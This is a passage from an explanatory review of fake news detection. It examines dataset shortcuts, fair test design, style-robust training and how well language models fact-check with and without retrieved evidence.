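Verma held out topics instead of datasets. Verma trained the classifiers on Reuters's political news and three of the six groups of fake articles, then tested them on Reuters's world news and the other three groups. Fake articles made up 12% of this test, compared with 46% of the random test, so Verma also calculated F1 with their share restored to 46%.

| Test articles | Word frequencies, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 | Word frequencies, F1 at 46% fake | DistilBERT, F1 at 46% fake |
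|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| New topics | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Later dates | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

DistilBERT did better than the other model on randomly chosen articles but much worse on new topics, where it labelled about 77% of the true articles as fake. Those true articles all came from Reuters, so DistilBERT can't have relied only on the agency's general style. It had probably also learned what Reuters's stories about American politics look like. Four more runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

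Verma trained the classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, with LIAR's ratings merged into true and fake. All of them scored below the 56% that labelling every statement true would have achieved. LIAR contains single statements, so this test changes the type of text as well as its source. Haroon tested transfer between ISOT and WELFake, which both contain full articles. XLM-RoBERTa scored 100% when trained and tested on ISOT and 98.8% when trained and tested on WELFake, but about 50% when trained on either one and tested on the other. Haroon also reports a macro F1 of 0.006 for one of these transfers, which is impossible at that accuracy, so the paper's figures call for some caution.

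*E-CaTCH* (2025) reports a contrary result for a detector that uses images and the timing of posts as well as text. After training on Fakeddit, the detector was about 88% accurate on two other collections, one about India and one about COVID-19. After training on either of those, it was about 89% accurate on Fakeddit. If these are two-way labels, it matched the best model by Nakamura and colleagues, which was trained on Fakeddit itself. This is surprising because many of Fakeddit's fake posts are optical illusions or bot-written titles, and few other collections contain anything similar.

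*Fake News Theories* (2026) found that the complexity, coherence and negativity of articles were moderately useful to a classifier on all three datasets it examined. The publisher's credibility, where available, mattered far more, accounting for 97% of the total feature importance on GossipCop. But a feature's importance within each dataset does not show that a classifier trained on one would work on another.

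#### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, compared five published classifiers, three of which use only text. They first deleted about 4,100 names of news sites from the articles. They then tested the classifiers on random articles, on articles published after the training period, and on articles from websites not included in training.

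The main measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random fake article a higher fake score than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5. RDEL is a text-only network that uses word and word-pair frequencies. On articles from 130 news sites, its AUC was 0.97 in the random test and 0.72 on unseen sites. One reason for the drop may be that traces of house style remained after the names were removed. The New York Times, for example, usually refers to the president as "Mr.".

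NELA, which measures style, emotion and complexity instead of counting particular words, was more stable. On articles about the 2016 election, its AUC was 0.80 in the random test, 0.82 on later articles and 0.73 on unseen sites.

The best classifier also depended on the measure. On election articles from unseen sites, CSI, which adds data from social media, ranked second by AUC and fourth by F1. AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks articles, while F1 also depends on how many it flags. CSI flagged few articles, which gave it the highest precision and the lowest recall of the five classifiers.

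All five classifiers wrongly flagged credible conservative-leaning sites more often than liberal-leaning ones. Bozarth and Budak suggest that the training data contained too few liberal-leaning fake news sites. If so, the classifiers had learned to use a site's politics as a sign of whether its news was fake. Four of the five also wrongly flagged small credible sites more often than large ones.

### Tests on later news

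News and its language change over time. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compared a model trained on past news with one updated monthly. On news from later months, the older model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 30% higher.

In Bozarth and Budak's study, two of the text-only fake news classifiers did worse on later articles than on randomly chosen ones. Verma's classifiers did nearly as well on ISOT's latest articles as on randomly chosen ones, because the publishers and their styles had stayed the same. Testing on later articles can therefore fail to show that a classifier relies on recognizing the publisher.

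For large language models, the date of the news also matters because a model's training data may have included reports about a false story. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, after its training data ended. GPT-4o classified 74.5% correctly when asked directly and 83.9% when the decision was organised as a debate. Labelling every item real would have been right 57% of the time. The test has no matching set of older items, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4o's accuracy improves when its training data covers the stories.

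*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) measures that benefit and concludes that memorised outcomes make language models look better at detecting misinformation than they are. Models that can search have a second advantage because they may find evidence written after the claim. A stricter test would use claims made after the model's training, each with dated evidence, but the paper reports that no such dataset exists yet.

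### Tests on reworded articles

If a classifier relies on style, rewording an article should change its prediction even when the facts stay the same. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) tested this in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* by having a language model rewrite true and fake test articles in different styles. The F1 scores of 13 detectors fell by 3 to 38 points, depending on the detector and dataset.

They then developed SheepDog, a training method that makes a classifier less sensitive to style. For each training article, a language model writes two more versions, one in a neutral or professional tone and one in a sensational or emotional tone. An extra term in the loss penalises the network for judging the three versions differently:

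style loss = ½ [D(p₁, p) + D(p₂, p)]

Here p is the pair of probabilities (true and fake) that the network assigns to the original, and p₁ and p₂ are the pairs it assigns to the two new versions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The usual loss for wrong labels still applies, and a third term trains the network to predict why an article is false, for instance because it lacks credible sources.

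The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa with ordinary training and with SheepDog. LUN is the University of Washington's collection of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Wu and colleagues combined these three types into a single fake class.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, original articles | Ordinary training, reworded | SheepDog, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GossipCop | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
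| LUN | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The reworded training articles account for nearly all of the improvement on LUN. SheepDog's score fell to 0.53 without them, but only to 0.85 without the third term. F1 on LUN was still 0.82 when LLaMA 2 replaced GPT-3.5 in training. This suggests that the improvement did not come just from the network learning GPT-3.5's style, which was possible because GPT-3.5 had rewritten both the training and the test articles.

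SheepDog also raised F1 on LUN's original articles from 0.82 to 0.93. Wu and colleagues attribute this gain to the test set containing articles from publishers absent from the training set, but they also describe splitting LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test must keep a classifier from scoring well by using features that merely accompany the label. The most important step is to put all of a publisher's articles in either the training set or the test set. Both sets need several publishers from each class, because holding out just one satire site would measure how much that site resembles the others, as with Stöckl's test on unseen publishers.

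Researchers could hold out forums in Fakeddit in the same way. They could train a classifier on satire from The Onion's forum and test it on satire from Waterford Whispers News, or train it on titles from one bot forum and test it on the other. This would hardly work for misleading content, because its three forums have little in common. Fakeddit has only one forum for manipulated content, so researchers can't use it to test whether a classifier recognises this category anywhere else.

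Topics and dates need separate tests, since a new publisher may cover the same events as one in the training data. To test for topic, researchers can put all articles about an event in either the training set or the test set. To test for date, they can use only test articles published after the training period. For a large language model, that period includes the original training as well as any later training on labelled news.

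Duplicates can undermine all of these precautions. In ISOT, 19% of the articles in an ordinary random test set also appeared word for word in the training data. Verma searched only for exact copies, so the share would probably be higher if near-duplicates were counted. One way to find near-duplicates is to list every five-word sequence in two articles and divide the number they share by the number that occur in either. Extra copies with the same label can be deleted. But if a hoax site has copied a satirical story, it is better to keep both versions and put them together in either the training set or the test set, because deleting one would remove the kind of case that a text-only classifier can't resolve.

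Researchers also need validation data from publishers and topics that are absent from training. In Verma's test, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics, but only 0.26 on articles from new topics.

If a simple classifier that receives only the date, the length or the 40 most common words scores well on a dataset, a larger network's high score on it is little evidence that the network can detect fake news. In 29 datasets of short claims, Thibault and colleagues' annotators found that at least half of the claims could not be assessed without a search. A program that classifies most of those claims correctly from the text alone may have memorized the answers or be using a shortcut.

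*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) combines rewording with a change of dataset by training detectors on PolitiFact and testing them on both original and emotionally neutral versions of LUN's articles.

Finally, the results should include the confusion table and, for every category, precision, recall and the number of test items. A single score for "fake" would not show whether a classifier had found the hoaxes and missed the satire. The number of items matters because rare categories give unstable results. The CheckThat! test had 31 "other" articles, so a single article changed recall by about three percentage points.

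## What knowledge, evidence and source information add

Outside information can settle many cases that the wording of a news item leaves open, but the kind of information needed depends on the case. A search may show that a story is false without showing whether its author was joking. A satire notice makes the joke clear even if nobody has checked the facts.

| What the wording leaves open | What can settle it | Example |
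|---|---|---|
| Whether an absurd event is possible | Knowledge of the world | An airliner in a cave whose entrances are too small for it |
| Whether a plausible event happened | Records, news reports and earlier fact-checks | A politician's false statistic |
| Whether the named newspaper published the article | The web address and the newspaper's archive | A copy of Der Spiegel's site at an address ending in .ltd |
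| Whether the author was joking | A satire notice, the publisher's other stories or readers' comments | A satirical story without its disclaimer |

### What a large language model brings from training

A large language model can classify an article without labelled training examples, unlike a fine-tuned classifier such as BERT, because it has learned many facts from a much larger body of text. It can also give reasons for its answer and, with a search tool, look for evidence.

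Early models did not always benefit from this knowledge. Hu, Sheng and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with BERT in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, using Weibo21, a set of Chinese social media posts, and GossipCop. They trained BERT on several thousand labelled items from each collection and tested both models on later items. The table gives macro F1 for true and fake items.

| Model and method | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
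|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question only | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to reason step by step | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, with four labelled examples | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, with four examples and reasoning | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 0.753 | 0.765 |

Hu and colleagues then sorted 500 of GPT-3.5's explanations from each collection by the kind of argument they used. Most were about the tone of the text or whether the event was plausible. In one, GPT-3.5 called it incredible that a local official had nine properties and six wives. Only 17% of the Chinese explanations and 24% of the English ones relied on specific facts, and GPT-3.5 did worse than average on those items. One false post announced that people in China could now marry at 18. GPT-3.5 labelled it real on the grounds that Chinese law already allowed this, although the minimum age is 22 for men and 20 for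 women.

Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was poor at detecting fake news itself but gave useful explanations, and they built a network that combines those explanations with BERT. To show the potential of combining the models, they calculate that choosing the right answer whenever BERT or either of two versions of GPT-3.5 gave it would produce a macro F1 of 0.91 on Weibo21 and 0.88 on GossipCop. These figures are not far above chance. With two possible labels, at least one of three coin flips is right 87.5% of the time, which gives a macro F1 of about 0.87 on Weibo21 and 0.82 on GossipCop.

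In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the English articles from the 2022 CheckThat! competition. Without training on the task, GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 0.428, compared with 0.339 for the winning team, even though it never used the "other" label. Its training data may have included fact-checks of some of these claims, so Pelrine and colleagues also collected LIAR-New, which contains 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked after the cutoff date for most of GPT-4's training data.

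Three people judged whether each statement contained enough information to be checked. They rated 927 statements as possible to assess, 581 as hard and 449 as impossible. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" is impossible to assess because it does not identify the senator. The next table compares GPT-4 with RoBERTa-large, which Pelrine and colleagues trained on the older LIAR statements.

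| Statements | GPT-4, macro F1 | RoBERTa-large, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to assess | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Hard | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Impossible | 0.59 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 did best where its knowledge could help. RoBERTa did best on statements that nobody could check from the text, so it was probably using a shortcut, such as wording common in statements rated false.

Pelrine and colleagues also let GPT-4 answer that it was uncertain. It did so for 906 statements, including about two-thirds of the impossible ones, and its macro F1 on the rest was 0.77, up from 0.69 on the full set. Being able to abstain is an advantage over a classifier that must always choose a category, but GPT-4 classified only about half the statements.

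A model's explanation can be sound even if it differs from a fact-checker's. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) examines how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B reason about scientific claims. GPT-5's reasoning matched that of human fact-checkers in only 19% of 158 cases, but in another 63% it was different yet still relevant and sufficient. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 12% and 75%, but it predicted the verdicts themselves poorly, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the label is right.

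### A search-based check, step by step

The false story about the plane in the Ozark cave shows how a check with a search tool would work.

1. The program extracts a claim that someone could check: explorers near Branson, Missouri, have found an airliner that vanished in 2013 with 212 people on board. It leaves out details such as the families' new hope.
2. It retrieves evidence. Useful searches would cover lists of missing aircraft, statements by the local police and aviation authorities, and earlier fact-checks.
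3. It compares the evidence with the claim. No list of missing aircraft includes such a flight.
4. It decides that the claim is false. To call the story satire, it would also have to find the notice on the original Facebook page.

Each step can fail. Some statements contain no complete claim to extract. For example, PolitiFact's archive includes "I said no to these big bank bailouts", which nobody can check without knowing who said it and which bailouts they meant.

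Retrieval is hardest when a story is new. Lead Stories took two days to publish its fact-check of the cave story. A search on the first day could still have exposed the story, because the loss of such an airliner would have left many records since 2013, and their absence is strong evidence that the story is false. Finding no reports of a fight at a town council meeting that morning would be very weak evidence that the fight didn't happen.

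A program can also go wrong in the comparison by counting copies of a story as separate confirmations. Suppose a site is five times as likely to report an event if it happened than if it did not, and the odds before the search are 1 to 20. If three sites investigated independently and all reported the event, the odds would be multiplied by 5 × 5 × 5, to 6.25 to 1, making the event 86% likely. If two of the sites only copied the third, the odds would rise only to 5 to 20, making it 20% likely. This matters because one operator can run many sites. The owner of AJUAnews apparently ran at least 104.

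Even with a reliable document, a model may add something the document does not support. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test of document summarising in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of this kind between 6.5% and 19.2%, with Gemini 4 Argon at 12.1%. These rates are for summarising, not fact-checking, but a model that misreports its evidence when checking a claim can reach the wrong verdict.

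### How much evidence helps

Good evidence can greatly raise a model's score, but some experiments nearly give the model the answer. Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 the PolitiFact article about each LIAR-New statement, with the final verdict removed. The March 2023 version's macro F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.79, and the June version reached 0.91. But the articles still contained the fact-checkers' reasoning, and no such article exists for a new claim.

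In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. Without search, the standard models had a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason at length did little better.

Search raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with it. Gemini hardly ever cited a source, whereas GPT-4o cited at least one in 64% of its answers, and 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. Much of GPT-4o's improvement may therefore come from finding the published verdict.

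DeVerna and colleagues also built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.90 and DeepSeek-V3's to 0.89. The researchers take this as a sign that models can reach the right verdict given the right information. However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the correct summary was among the closest three for 96% of the claims, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. This is useful for falsehoods that PolitiFact has already checked, but it doesn't show that the model can investigate new claims.

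*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of retrieval more directly. It compared nine systems on four datasets and replaced their retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by people. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, so poor retrieval caused many of the errors.

Irrelevant or misleading evidence can make models perform worse. On ClimateCheck, a set of claims about the climate, models that received only the claim beat two of the best retrieval systems from a 2025 competition. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this to noise in the evidence. The claim-only models may also have used shortcuts in the wording, which would make the result weaker evidence against retrieval.

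#### Breaking news

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle evidence that arrives over time. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. The models received evidence from up to three days before the event, up to the day of the headline, or up to three days after it. They could answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous", and "ambiguous" was correct whenever the evidence so far did not settle the claim. The table gives macro F1.

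| Model | Three days before | Day of the headline | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Before the event, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims. GPT-5.2 classified 81% correctly at that stage. Llama 3.3 classified only 24% correctly because it kept labelling claims "real" or "fake" when it had too little evidence for either. A model this overconfident would be a poor choice for checking rumours in the first hours after an event.

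The test is easier than checking real breaking news in two ways. Xu and colleagues selected events that news organisations had already reported, so good evidence usually existed by the day of the headline. They also supplied the evidence, mainly as the titles, sources and dates of web pages, so the models didn't have to search for it.

#### Chatbots in everyday use

Two tests from August 2026 gave different impressions of everyday chatbots. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several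 chatbots when it asked about false claims circulating online, both before and after publishing its own articles about them.

The two results are compatible because the chatbots were tested on different claims. Researchers may have documented a state's propaganda for months, while a new fake image may have no reliable coverage. But Full Fact's result also shows that a chatbot may miss a published fact-check or use it incorrectly.

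### Domain and source reputation

Comparing a web address with a list of genuine ones exposes a cloned newspaper, and the age of a website can expose an invented one. Reputation is weaker evidence because it describes a publisher's record rather than the article. It works like the prior probability in Bayes' rule. Suppose that 90% of a site's stories are false and that an article's wording is twice as likely in a true story as in a false one. The odds that the article is true are then 20 to 90, which is a probability of about 18%. A program would do better to guess that the article is false, but it would make the same guess about an accurate story from that site with the same wording. A new site has no record, and an operator can abandon a domain once it has a bad one.

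A program that searches must also decide which sources to trust. DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT-4o search models mostly cited sites that NewsGuard rates as highly reliable. These sites also tended to have left-leaning audiences, even with PolitiFact excluded. The study does not establish whether this lean comes from a bias in the models, a bias in the search tool or a real difference in the accuracy of the available sources.

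### Comments and metadata on Fakeddit

Readers often point out a joke or a fake, so their comments should help a classifier. Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Multimodal Detection of Information Disorder from Social Media*, tested this on Fakeddit, using the classes fake and not fake. Their network has one BERT model for the title, another for the comments, an image network, and a small network for metadata, mainly the number of comments and the share of votes that are positive.

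| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Metadata | 77.3% |
| Image | 81.5% |
| Comments | 86.5% |
| Title | 88.1% |
| Title and image | 91.0% |
| Title, image and metadata | 92.8% |
| Title, image and comments | 95.0% |
| All four | 95.5% |

Adding comments to the title and image reduced the error rate from 9% to 5%. Without the image, the title and comments together scored only 85.7%, less than the title alone, probably because of how that version was trained. Kirchknopf's thesis shows that it adjusted its weights once every 2,048 items, compared with once every 96 for the version that also received the image. It therefore made about a twentieth as many adjustments in each pass through the data, and it was still training when it reached the limit of ten passes.

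It matters more whether the extra inputs help the network judge a post or just reveal its forum, which determines the label. There is good reason to suspect that metadata helps by revealing the forum. The vote ratio alone gave an accuracy of 74.1%, compared with 61% for always answering "fake". But the ratio was missing for 30% of the training items, and Kirchknopf filled these gaps with an extreme value that the network could easily recognise.

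The items without a vote ratio are probably manipulated content, which consists of replies in Reddit's photoshopbattles forum. Reddit records a vote ratio for posts but not for replies. The numbers also fit, since manipulated content makes up 29% of Norabid and colleagues' sample, in which every item has an image. If this is right, a program could be correct about 69% of the time without using any votes, by labelling every item without a ratio fake and all others true.

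The number of comments alone gave 75.6%. This count may also indicate the forum, because a large forum attracts more discussion than a small one. Neither number would be much help on another website, where the audience and voting system are different.

Comments are harder to assess. A reader's comment that a story comes from The Onion is real evidence of satire. But users of savedyouaclick may thank someone for sparing them a click, users of pareidolia discuss which face they can see, and in the two bot forums, bots write the comments as well as the posts. A network can use these patterns to identify the forum without learning how readers react to false news.

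A result from another network also suggests that Fakeddit's replies may reveal the forum. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar describe a network by Xie and colleagues that combined a post's text and image with the attitude of its replies. It was 96.6% accurate on a reduced version of Fakeddit but only 76.5% accurate on PHEME, a collection of tweets about news events, where always answering "real" would be right 66% of the time. The collections differ in many ways, so the gap does not prove that the replies reveal the forum, but it does show that the high score is specific to Fakeddit.

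Kirchknopf and colleagues' 95.5% is therefore not a good estimate of how much comments and metadata would help elsewhere. It also covers only two classes, so it does not show whether comments help separate satire from misleading content or posts by bots. Holding out whole forums and removing items that lack a vote ratio would make a better test.

### The case for text-only systems

A text-only classifier can label a post as soon as it appears, before it has comments or votes and usually before anyone has fact-checked it. It can also process text that arrives without its source, such as a message copied into a private chat. Search-based systems can start early too, but they depend on what other people have already published. *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (2024) describes a compromise in which a language model follows a series of checks designed by experts and needs no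 labelled training data or reader reactions.

Cost is a weaker argument for small classifiers than it used to be. In Xu and colleagues' test, the most expensive run cost $9.27 for 4,392 claims. At that price, a million posts would cost about $2,100. Qwen3-30B cost about a fourteenth as much as GPT-5.2 and scored only two points lower on average. These prices exclude searching for evidence, which the researchers had already collected. BERT is still much cheaper and can run on an ordinary computer.

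A small classifier is also easier to keep unchanged. Pelrine and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-4 the same instructions for judging LIAR statements, and accuracy fell from 66.5% with the March 2023 version to 56.0% with the June version. A company that relies on another firm's model may have to repeat its tests after every update. A classifier the company runs itself will give the same answers until someone retrains it, although they may become less accurate as the news changes.

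Text-only classifiers are therefore most useful for choosing what to check first. Sending only the 5% of posts that look most suspicious to a search-based system cuts the number of searches by 95%. But a hoax written in the style of ordinary news may never reach that system. Checking a random sample of the remaining posts as well would help estimate how many such hoaxes the classifier misses, and posts that are spreading quickly could go straight to the search-based system whatever their wording.
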